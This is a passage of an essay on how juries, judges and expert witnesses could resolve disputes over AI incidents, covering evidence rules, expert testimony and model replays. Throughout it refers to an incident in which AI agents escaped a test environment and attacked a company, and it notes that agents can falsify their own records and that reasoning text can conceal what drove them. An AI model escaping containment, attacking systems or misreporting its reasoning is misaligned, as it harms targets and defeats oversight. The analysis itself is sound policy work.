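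Much of the argument concerned data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla had said it couldn't find the data, but a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, and their experts used it to reconstruct what the system had detected. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose. The jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

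The jurors divided the blame, which suggests that they weighed the responsibility of both the driver and Tesla. They accepted Tesla's main point, that the driver was mostly at fault, but still held the company responsible for part of the harm. The verdict can't show that they understood how Autopilot works, and they may not have needed to. They could judge whether Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, and whether it had been straightforward about the missing data, much as they would for any manufacturer. The punitive award is harder to interpret because it may reflect either a careful view of Tesla's conduct before the crash or anger about how the company handled the data, which had no bearing on how safe the car was.

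In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case about the design of Instagram and YouTube. A young woman had argued that features meant to keep people watching had made her addicted as a child and damaged her mental health. Jurors later told reporters that they had paid attention to the credibility of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and that his testimony had seemed inconsistent.

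An executive's lack of credibility is a good reason to doubt their testimony about what the company knew, but a poor guide to whether Instagram made this particular woman ill. That is a medical question, which an executive could get right or wrong whether honest or evasive. The jurors may well have kept the two issues apart, but the remark illustrates how a company's witnesses can win or lose a technical case for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

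### Citizens' juries on medical AI

Citizens' juries offer more hopeful evidence of how much lay people can learn about AI. In 2019, researchers in England assembled two juries of 18 people, in Manchester and Coventry, for five days each. The jurors heard from experts and then considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions, even if this made it less accurate. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues later reported that the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared about explanations at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice.

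To reach those conclusions, the jurors had to understand that a more accurate system may be harder to explain, and that the balance between the two could differ from one use to another. People with no technical background could evidently understand this after a week of teaching. Deciding how much risk a developer may impose on other people would require roughly the same level of understanding.

But advising on policy is a much easier test than judging a disputed fact. Nobody can say that the 18 people in Manchester were wrong to prefer accuracy, so we can't tell from their conclusions whether they misunderstood any of the evidence. A jury deciding why an agent attacked a company can get the answer wrong. A policy panel can also leave a technical disagreement unsettled and recommend more research, whereas a review jury's purpose is to settle it.

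Expert witnesses also behave differently at a citizens' jury than they would at a hearing about an AI incident. At a citizens' jury, they mostly want the jurors to understand the subject, and the organisers try to balance what they say. Even so, *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* reports that a few jurors at two citizens' juries on medical data doubted the expert witnesses' impartiality, though most saw no bias. One juror thought some presentations were better than others because someone was trying to manipulate the proceedings. That suspicion was probably mistaken, but it would often be correct at a hearing, where each side pays for its own experts and rehearses them.

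## Expert witnesses and how they are examined

When each side pays for its own experts, jurors will often hear two qualified people contradict each other. Learned Hand, later a widely admired American judge, described the difficulty in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. Expert witnesses may give opinions because they have special knowledge, and courts call them when jurors know too little to decide a question alone. If two experts disagree, the jurors need that same knowledge to decide which one is right.

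Saks (2023), writing for American state judges, points out that a judge who screens experts has the same difficulty. Saks calls relying instead on a witness's credibility "more of an illusion than a solution".

Hand thought it a mistake to treat experts as witnesses for one side. He wanted a board of experts, or a single expert called by neither side, to tell the jury which general propositions applied. The jurors would then apply them to the facts. In an AI case, the board might explain how often reasoning text leaves out what influenced a model, but not why these particular agents attacked. This works well in a settled science, but in a young field the experts may disagree about the general propositions too.

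### Five ways to choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether novices can have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He compared such a novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. For experts, Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record.

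Suppose two experts testify about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's expert says that impossible tasks caused the agents to attack, so they would not attack during ordinary work. Hugging Face's expert says that training had taught the model to get past obstacles by any means, and that the impossible tasks only gave it an occasion to do so.

Jurors can't check most of the technical premises, but they can notice whether an expert answers an objection. Hugging Face's expert might ask why about 500 of the 1,200 agents in contact never joined the attack if impossible tasks explain it. If OpenAI's expert replies that those agents had tasks they could solve, the dispute about causes becomes a question of fact that jurors can check against the records. If the reply is merely quick and fluent, it may show only that the expert is good at debating, a danger Goldman recognised.

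A majority among expert witnesses is weak evidence if its members copied each other. Suppose three experts are each right 70 percent of the time and think independently. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70 percent of the time. If one of the two is only repeating the other, the split is really one against one, and the majority has a 50 percent chance of being right. Experts on AI incidents may share a source without intending to. METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and two experts who relied on the same model to summarise the same records could easily share its mistakes.

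Degrees, licences and professional honours record what other specialists thought of someone's competence. Nobody licenses people to explain why AI agents misbehave, and a doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can build or study models, which is not quite the same skill. Credentials could help jurors reject an impostor, but the experts on both sides would probably have good ones.

Checking an expert's interests is the easiest test for jurors to apply, since they know from ordinary life how money and loyalty affect people. Interests can bias even honest experts. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues reported paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence. But if both sides have paid their experts,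 jurors have reason to be wary of both, so the test doesn't help them choose.

Jurors can partly judge experts by their record of predictions, just as a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Hardly anyone has a long record of explaining AI incidents, but a hearing could create a short one by having each expert write down what they expect before anybody runs the replays. OpenAI's expert might predict that agents given solvable tasks would attack in at most 5 percent of runs, while Hugging Face's expert might predict about 30 percent. If the agents attacked in 15 of 60 runs, or 25 percent, jurors could see that the first prediction was badly wrong without understanding neural networks.

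Jurors may need expertise to apply these tests properly, because they have to know which honours matter and whether an experiment is a fair test of the dispute. Written predictions reduce this problem, because both experts must agree beforehand on what would count against them. The experts won't always agree, and a result of nine attacks in 60 might leave both claiming to be half right. Even so, I expect written predictions to help lay jurors more than any other form of evidence.

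### Gatekeeping

Before jurors choose between experts, a judge decides which experts they may hear, a task that American lawyers call gatekeeping. For most of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted a scientific method only if specialists in the field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method themselves. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, explains that judges were to ask whether the theory can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, and what its error rate is. General acceptance became one factor among several. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to engineers and other experts whose work is technical rather than strictly scientific, which would include most witnesses in an AI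 case.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The side offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An amendment added the phrase "more likely than not" to the rule in December 2023. Furman (2026), chair of the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been letting jurors weigh the requirements instead of first deciding whether the testimony met them. The amendment also reworded the fourth requirement to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support.

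An expert on replays should pass this test fairly easily, because other people can repeat the runs and calculate the uncertainty. An expert who claimed to have found a pattern for "deception" inside the model would have more difficulty, because methods for looking inside a model still often fail. A judge might well exclude a confident opinion that depended on such a method.

Gatekeeping does not solve Hand's problem, because two experts who contradict each other can both pass. Many judges also understand the science poorly, as the survey by Gatowski and colleagues showed. A judge's approval can also mislead jurors. N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks reported in 2009 that people found weak research more persuasive when an expert presented it in a trial than when they saw it outside court, apparently because they assumed that a judge had checked it. Whoever presides over a review jury should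 tell the jurors that permission to testify is not a sign that the expert is right.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers witnesses, so it leaves a gap when the opinion comes from a machine. A police officer might run a photograph through face-recognition software and report the match without knowing how the software works. The officer is not testifying as an expert, and nobody can cross-examine the software.

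In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a human witness who gave the same evidence. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

According to the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the rule drew 59 comments, of which three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint was that it was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, called "machine-generated" a "vast and vague term" that would literally cover a computer printout. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, replied that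 the rule covered only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, not ordinary data records. His reading of the text is fair, but so many lawyers misread the rule that its wording clearly needed work.

Other critics disagreed about whether the problem existed. One lawyer wrote that nobody would offer machine-learning evidence without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union replied, in effect, that prosecutors already do so, using police officers who know only how to operate a tool. It wanted the rule to always require an expert. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see what problems arose.

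On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. A new draft replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence" and required advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. According to Furman, the committee wanted technology specialists to examine the draft before asking for public comment again.

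The draft's explanatory note sensibly recommends that courts usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that tests found a low error rate. But the tests must resemble the case. In an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reproduces in part, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito describe a system that learned to recognise photographs of horses by a copyright tag in the corner. It would have done very well on more photographs from the same collection but failed on photographs of horses without the tag.

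The committee scheduled its next meeting, with a conference on the draft, for 15 October 2026 in Boston (PolicyRisk, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, 2026). In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ, a group that speaks for corporate defendants and their lawyers, urged the committee to consider whether anyone can properly challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. This is a good question because the draft would let a party use an expert to satisfy the judge and then show the jury only the output.

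The rule's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Ontario may move sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported on 3 November that the province's rules committee expected to have a text that month.

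One alternative is to treat AI output as hearsay. A witness generally can't repeat what someone else said outside court to prove that it was true. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who proposes extending this rule to statements by AI systems. Courts would use the rule's existing exceptions to decide which statements jurors may hear. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin would presumably reply that courts have long admitted some statements by people who can't be cross-examined, and have rules for choosing which.

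### Evidence from an AI and evidence about one

All these proposals concern AI output that a party offers as proof of something else, such as who appears in a photograph. Much of the evidence in a contested AI incident is about what an AI system did, and Rule 707 would cover only part of that evidence.

The rule would not apply to a log of an agent's commands, because the log records conduct rather than opinion. A court would mainly ask whether the log was authentic, which could be in doubt when agents can falsify their own records. The summaries that METR's analysis agents wrote interpret the evidence as an expert would, so the rule would cover them if a party offered them without expert testimony. If a METR researcher relied on the summaries while testifying, Rule 702 would already apply, and the researcher would have to show that the summaries were reliable.

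Courts have begun to scrutinize experts' reliance on AI models. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court rejected the calculations of an expert who had checked them with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The judge tried the same question several times and got a different figure each time. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), by contrast, a federal court accepted an engineer who had used ChatGPT only to confirm a conclusion he had already drawn from his own experience. An expert on an AI incident who needs a model to summarize millions of words of transcripts can't limit its use in that way. The expert should at least save every prompt and answer, and have people check a random sample of the summaries against the transcripts.

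Reasoning text could count either as conduct or as a statement that jurors are asked to believe. When an agent writes that an attack is out of scope and attacks anyway, the text is part of its conduct. When a developer offers the agent's innocent explanation as the true cause, it asks jurors to believe a machine's statement. Bellin's approach might produce a sensible result here. Hearsay law lets a party use statements that its opponent's employees made about their work while employed, but generally doesn't let the employer use them in its own favour. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, which no rule yet requires, jurors could hear the agent's admissions but not its excuses. That would fit the evidence that reasoning text is more reliable when it incriminates the agent than when it clears it.

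### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Any method of examining experts can make jurors more doubtful, but it helps only if they come to doubt the weaker expert more than the better one. Psychologists call this sensitivity, and they use scepticism to mean increased doubt regardless of an expert's quality. Several popular methods have produced mainly scepticism.

In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer questions an expert after the side that called the expert has finished. The lawyer may ask leading questions, which suggest the answer. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weak testimony that the judge admits.

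Some evidence supports its confidence. Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Bull Kovera reported in 2015 that cross-examination could teach mock jurors to recognise a study without a control group, if the lawyer's questions were scientifically informed. This is encouraging because jurors often miss such flaws by themselves, but it depends on a lawyer who understands the science. A lawyer who didn't know that the runs with a warning had also used a newer model wouldn't ask about it.

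Opposing experts did worse in a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera. Mock jurors read a trial in which a defence expert relied on research that was either sound or flawed. In some versions, a prosecution expert criticised the research. This made the jurors more sceptical of the defence expert whether or not the research was sound. The jurors only read a transcript, so a live exchange might work better, but the result is a reason not to assume that opposing experts will help jurors tell sound research from flawed research.

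Cross-examination is better at exposing how an expert reached an opinion. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026), for example, describes an expert whom 3M hired to defend it in a lawsuit over an explosion at a Houston factory. The blast killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes, and residents alleged that 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. The expert used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report. His prompts became public and showed that he had asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

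Jurors who saw that prompt would know that the expert had chosen the conclusion before the program wrote the argument. A lawyer could make the point more vividly by changing the figure in the prompt from 0 to 100 percent and showing jurors the new report. If it read just as well, the polish of the original would not be evidence that its conclusion was right.

But the prompt doesn't prove that 3M was at fault. Federal investigators traced the leak to a worn and badly crimped hose, and jurors could reject the expert's report and still decide for 3M on other evidence. This kind of cross-examination also exposes careless experts more easily than biased ones. An expert who reaches the client's preferred conclusion without typing it into a chatbot leaves no such record, and federal rules protect draft reports and most conversations between experts and lawyers from disclosure. A review jury's rules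 should require experts to disclose their prompts along with their data, but jurors should not assume that an expert with unremarkable prompts is impartial.

### Other ways to question experts

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert, either one the parties agree on or one the judge chooses. The expert reports findings to both sides, and either side may question the expert before and during the trial. Each side can still call its own experts. In civil cases, the parties share the appointed expert's fee as the judge directs.

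Judges seldom appoint their own expert witnesses. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one federal judge in five had ever done so. Those judges reported that the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's view. The experts may have been right, or judges and juries may have deferred to them instead of judging the evidence themselves. If jurors simply follow the appointed expert, they will be no more accurate than that expert, and there is little reason to use a jury of twelve.

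Neutrality is also hard to guarantee. In the 1990s, a federal judge appointed four scientists to study whether silicone breast implants caused disease. After about two years, they reported finding no convincing evidence that the implants did. Lawyers for the women suing over the implants objected that one of the four had accepted money from an implant manufacturer for other work during the study, but the judge let the panel's evidence stand. Researchers who study AI models often rely on developers for access, computing time or grants, so similar objections would be common.

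Australian courts developed a different method, in which opposing experts testify together. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the hearing they take the oath together, and the judge leads a discussion of each disputed point. The experts may question each other, and the lawyers question them afterwards. In 2016, England's Civil Justice Council reported that most judges and lawyers who had used the method thought it saved time and improved the evidence.

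Those opinions come from professionals in trials without juries, so they don't show that lay people would understand more. The joint statement still seems useful for a jury, because jurors can see from it which parts of the science they can take as settled. The discussion is riskier, since a forceful expert could dominate a hesitant one who was right. It would help to give each expert the same time on each point, and to put a transcript or replay results on screen so that jurors could see what the experts were arguing about.

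Jurors receive a neutral tutorial before the experts testify. Someone both sides accept explains the basic ideas, or the jurors watch a film or read a short guide. Britain's leading scientific academies have written such guides for judges on DNA evidence and on identifying people by how they walk. Such teaching can increase jurors' knowledge, as the film about patents did, but it may not improve their decisions. In 2015 Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson tested an instruction that New Jersey judges give jurors about the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence. Mock jurors who heard it convicted less often, but it made them distrust good identifications about as much as bad ones.

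A tutorial that listed everything wrong with replays might have the same effect. A better tutorial would show the jurors two invented replays, one well designed and one with no control group, and let them work out the difference. The tutor should use an imaginary incident, because an example resembling the real one could favour a side.

In some courts, jurors can also question witnesses. They write a question down, the judge discusses it with the lawyers out of the jury's hearing, and the judge puts it to the witness if the rules of evidence permit. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod had judges try this in an experiment covering 160 real trials, reported in 1994. Jurors asked only a handful of questions per trial, and those who could ask felt better informed. The researchers found no sign that jurors became advocates, but also no clear evidence that the questions helped uncover the truth. The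 Delaware experiment on DNA evidence found no gain in understanding from jurors' questions.

Written questions are still worth allowing, since they take little effort and show the experts what the jurors have missed. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has prepared safeguards for the practice and lists them for inclusion in a handbook for federal judges. A review jury could go further and let jurors ask for a replay. If a juror wonders whether the agent would have stopped after a clearer warning, an operator could run that version overnight, so the jurors would not have to depend on two experts' guesses.

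### Access to the model

None of these methods works well if only one side's expert has studied the model. Goldman compares that expert to the only eyewitness at the scene. OpenAI's engineers could rerun the main model in the Hugging Face case if the company allowed it, but an expert for Hugging Face would have to rely on records that OpenAI had selected. Jurors might then reasonably prefer OpenAI's expert because that expert knew more, and still reach the wrong answer.

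Courts can order a company to hand over evidence but cannot easily tell whether it has handed over everything. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta disclosed that it had trained its AI on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me". An omission was easy to suspect because most people know roughly how many issues magazines publish. Few people could guess how many internal tests a developer had run, or notice that some were missing.

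The explanatory note to the revised Rule 707 suggests what a fair system would need. It tells courts to consider what records an AI system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system. One comment summarised by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules adds that the records should identify the exact model version and reveal any tampering. The note is about AI output, but the same checks make even more sense when the model's own conduct is in dispute.

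A review jury would first need the model to be preserved. After an incident, the developer should keep the exact version, along with its instructions, tools and settings. It should also deposit a digital fingerprint of the model's files with an outside body, which could later confirm that nobody had substituted a different version. OpenAI's decision to encrypt the main model after the attack is compatible with this, as long as OpenAI keeps the key.

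A neutral operator should then run the replays. Experts for each side would specify the versions they wanted, and the operator would run them in a sealed environment and give both sides the complete results. Neither expert would need a copy of the model, which would address much of the developer's concern about secrecy and some of the public's about safety. Patent courts already do something similar with secret software, letting the other side's expert read the code on a computer with no internet connection. Replaying an attack by hundreds of agents would be far more dangerous than reading code, and in some cases the operator might have to run a smaller version that leaves part of the dispute unresolved.

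Both sides must also disclose every replay they run, including private ones. Suppose a model attacks in 30 percent of runs. A set of 20 runs will contain two or fewer attacks only about 4 percent of the time. If the developer privately runs ten such sets, the chance that at least one has so few attacks rises to about 30 percent. Its expert could then truthfully present that set alone, and even skilled jurors could not detect the other nine.

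Equal access also costs money. Investigators need about 60 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a warning cut the attack rate from 30 to 10 percent. A large developer can easily pay for that, but a small company or an injured person may not be able to, especially if many agents have to run together for days. If the developer paid the victim's expert directly, the expert would depend on the developer, which the rules are meant to prevent. It would be better for all large developers to pay into a common fund, which would give each side the same number of runs and pay experts the same fee whatever they concluded.

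Experts should disclose their own ties as well. Federal civil rules already require most paid experts to state their fee and list the cases they have testified in during the previous four years. For an AI incident, disclosure should also cover past employment, shares, research grants, free use of models, and any agreement that limits what the expert may say. Such agreements can restrict an investigation, as METR's with OpenAI did. Excluding everyone with a tie would leave very few experts, so jurors should hear about the ties and weigh them.

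A developer might still delete its model or refuse to let anyone rerun it. Federal courts can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from its opponent. Review juries could adopt a similar rule for models. If a developer withheld a model that it could safely have provided, jurors could infer that the replays would have been unfavourable to the developer. If it deleted the model for a genuine safety reason, they should not draw that inference, and should treat whether the conduct would recur as an open question.

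## Which questions should go to jurors and which to experts

One way to divide the work is to ask lay people about values and about how institutions behaved, and to leave the diagnosis of technical failures to specialists. The essay that argues against sending AI incidents to citizens' assemblies proposes this division. Its writer thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, and to judging afterwards whether an institution kept to accepted norms. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set in advance. The writer would exclude assemblies completely only from diagnosis.

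Organisations that promote citizens' assemblies mostly agree. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) explains that such panels usually get normative or political questions, though nobody can completely separate these from technical ones. It adds that randomly selected groups have made good decisions even in highly technical fields. It cites the public dialogues run by Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body, but those dialogues only advised on policy.

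### Time, knowledge and dangerous information

One of the essay's three reasons for keeping diagnosis away from assemblies is time, which matters less for a review jury because it would sit after the investigation. But some findings lose their value if they come late. Once a developer has replaced a model, few people need to know how often the old one would have attacked. A finding that managers ignored a warning stays useful for much longer, because the same managers will probably supervise the next model. It would make sense for experts to report on recurrence within weeks and for jurors to consider the managers' conduct later.

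The essay's second reason is that diagnosis takes specialised knowledge. An investigation only partly solves this problem. Jurors would choose between finished explanations instead of inventing their own, but mock jurors have often missed serious flaws in research, and even a careful jury can be unable to choose between two qualified experts who disagree. Some questions within an incident need less specialised knowledge than others, though. A juror who can't tell whether a replay had a proper control group can still understand an email in which an engineer asks for another day to check the system.

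The third reason is that the information needed for a diagnosis may be dangerous to share. If jurors learned exactly how the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, one of them might leak the method, and the risk grows with the size of the panel. If each person had a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 3 percent for three experts and 22 percent for 25 jurors.

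Courts have trusted juries with secret evidence. In 2014 and 2015, the Old Bailey in London heard much of the evidence against Erol Incedal, a law student accused of planning a terrorist attack, behind closed doors, and the judge warned the jurors never to reveal it. In an AI case, jurors would seldom need the dangerous details. To judge whether OpenAI should have delayed its restart, they would have to know that the agents still had a way to communicate and what the staff knew about it, but not which commands the agents typed. The commands matter mainly for deciding how hard the route was to find, which jurors would have to leave to a security engineer.

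### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, devised the most ambitious plan for separating facts from values. In 1967 he proposed an institution, known as the science court, for settling scientific disputes that mattered to government. A presidential advisory group recommended trying it in 1976.

In a science court, scientists on each side of a dispute, such as whether a food additive caused cancer, would state their factual claims and challenge their opponents'. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result. *Proposed Science Court* describes an equivalent of cross-examination for exposing weak claims. The judges would then publish what was known and what was not, and their conclusions would stand only until new evidence appeared. Elected officials, not the judges, would decide whether to ban the additive.

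Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, still defended separating the two. He argued that scientists accept an unwelcome fact when repeated and varied attempts to disprove it have failed, and that if anybody's values determine which facts people accept, "we depart from science". He was right that wishes must not decide findings, such as when a developer hoping for a clean result judges whether a replay counts as misbehaviour. But keeping values out of a finding altogether is harder than preventing wishful thinking.

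The United States never set up a permanent science court. Critics objected that the name would give a provisional opinion too much authority, and that whoever chose the questions could steer the result. A court that estimated the chance of a reactor accident, for instance, would not address who should have to live near the reactor. Even Martin (1977), who defended Kantrowitz's model and suggested refinements in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, ended by asking whether the court was worth the trouble.

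The most important criticism was that questions of fact can't be separated from questions of value. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981) gives the example of an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful. Mazur points out that it is inherently hard to prove that something has no effect. The judges could keep asking for more studies forever, so at some point they have to decide that people have looked hard enough.

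A developer who says it has repaired a model faces the same problem as the defenders of apple juice. Even 300 replays without an attack can't quite rule out an attack rate of 1 percent. Whether that is enough depends on how many agents the developer will run and how much harm one attack would do.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has revived the science court without its strict division between facts and values. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she explains that Kantrowitz wanted a factual stage first, with values discussed later, and hoped to end the public confusion that disagreeing scientists caused. In her version, scientists argue their cases before a jury of citizens, who decide a question of policy. This is closer to a review jury than Kantrowitz's court was, but her jurors would decide what to do rather than what had happened.

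### How much proof is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner had already given a general argument against the division in 1953:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists have to make value judgements in their work as scientists.

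Rudner pointed out that people want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The reasoning can be put into figures. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a developer was careless, that wrongly condemning a careful developer does harm *a*, and that wrongly clearing a careless one does harm *b*. Condemning the developer risks an expected harm of (1 − p) × a, and clearing it risks p × b. Condemning does less expected harm when

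p > a / (a + b).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. It rises to 80 percent if a wrongful condemnation is four times as bad as a wrongful clearance, and falls to 20 percent if a wrongful clearance is four times as bad. An engineer may be the best person to estimate *p*, but no one can work out *a* and *b* from engineering.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others act on it. Rudner had anticipated this and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which raises the same question again. Rudner's answer is valid but proves less than he wanted, because an expert who reports "between 50 and 80 percent" leaves much more of the decision to others than one who reports "proved".

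Jeffrey's reply is harder to defend for choices made earlier in the analysis. For example, METR's count of agents interested in tampering depended heavily on how strict the definition was. A person who thought it worse to miss a dishonest agent than to accuse an honest one would choose a loose definition. Jurors can't realistically approve every such choice, but experts can give the results under both a strict and a loose definition and explain the difference, so that jurors at least know a choice was made.

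It is more practical to decide who should answer a question by asking what knowledge it requires, and who has it, than by asking whether it concerns facts or values. The line between facts and values is a poor guide. Whether OpenAI's staff had read a particular warning by 7 July is a matter of fact, yet an engineer is no better placed than a shop assistant to judge whether a witness is lying about it. The adequacy of a security check sounds like a value judgement, but nobody can assess it without knowing what such checks can find.

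### Patents and very large lawsuits

American courts have had to divide questions this way in patent cases. Herbert Markman held a patent on a system that could maintain an "inventory" to help dry cleaners track customers' clothes. He sued Westview Instruments, whose product recorded invoices but did not track the clothes through the shop. A jury decided for Markman, but the trial judge overruled it, holding that an inventory had to include the clothes themselves.

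In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously held that judges, not juries, interpret patents. The Court found no clear answer in history, so it relied on practical reasons. It reasoned that judges are trained to interpret documents, and that a patent should mean the same thing in every court so other inventors know what it forbids. Juries still decide whether a product does what the patent describes.

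Judges have not been especially reliable at interpreting patents. In 2001 Kimberly Moore, then a law professor, reported that the appeals court had found about a third of the interpretations it reviewed to be wrong. Losing parties may have appealed mainly the doubtful ones, so judges' overall record is probably better, but giving a hard question to a professional doesn't guarantee a right answer.

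The argument about consistency applies well to AI. Suppose a published safety standard requires developers to test agents in an "isolated" environment. If one review jury decided that isolation allowed a connection to an internal software server and the next decided that it didn't, developers wouldn't know what to build. Whoever presides should take technical advice and settle what such words mean, and the jurors should then decide whether the developer met the standard.

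American courts have disagreed about whether a whole lawsuit can be too complicated for a jury. The Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases, but in a footnote to *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970) the Supreme Court listed "the practical abilities and limitations of juries" among the things to consider. Two federal appeals courts then reached opposite conclusions:

- In 1979, in a case about the collapse of a property company, the Ninth Circuit refused to recognise any exception for complexity. It doubted that a single judge would necessarily understand the evidence better than a jury.
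- In 1980, in a case about Japanese television makers accused of conspiring against their American competitors, the Third Circuit held that fairness could forbid a jury if jurors would be unable to decide rationally. Nine years of preparation had produced millions of documents, and the trial was likely to last a year.

The Supreme Court has never settled the dispute. The Third Circuit was surely right that a verdict from jurors who didn't understand the case would be unfair to both sides, and the Ninth Circuit was right to ask whether a judge would do better. But both courts were considering who should decide the entire case. The organisers of a review jury could remove only the questions that jurors can't answer.

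### Fraud trials in England

England is having a similar argument about whether juries should try complex fraud cases. Vickers, Baloch and Bacon complain in *Abolishing jury trial in complex fraud* that the argument is an old one. In 1986, an official committee recommended trying these cases without juries. Parliament passed a provision to allow this in 2003, but it never came into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

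In July 2025 a review of the criminal courts by Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, proposed judge-only trials again. Firth's *Judge or jury?* explains that Leveson's Recommendation 44 covered frauds that involved hidden dishonesty or were too complex for the general public to understand. The law firm WilmerHale's *UK Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) objected that this proposal rested on anecdotes rather than empirical evidence. The objection is fair, although lawyers who defend companies have their own interest in how such trials work. Evidence either way is scarce because English law largely prevents researchers from asking jurors what they said to each other during a real case.

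The government put a version of the proposal into clause 4 of its Courts and Tribunals Bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026) records a committee of MPs debating it in April. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, described a suitable case, in which prosecutors might use thousands of pages of bank records, encrypted messages and expert accounting evidence to trace money through dozens of companies in several countries. Yasmin Qureshi, a Labour MP and former prosecutor, replied that in years of practice she had never seen a jury look confused or overwhelmed. She argued that prosecutors would have to explain the same documents to a judge, who would also be confused if the explanation was poor.

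Qureshi's experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because jurors can look attentive and still misunderstand. Jessica Brown-Fuller, a Liberal Democrat MP, offered a more useful argument in the debate. She cited the retired fraud judge Geoffrey Rivlin, who holds that juries in fraud cases decide whether people were dishonest and need not resolve technical points. The accountants trace the money, often without much dispute, and the jurors decide whether the defendant meant to deceive anyone. An AI case would often lack this division of work, because the experts may disagree about why the agents attacked as well as about who was to blame.

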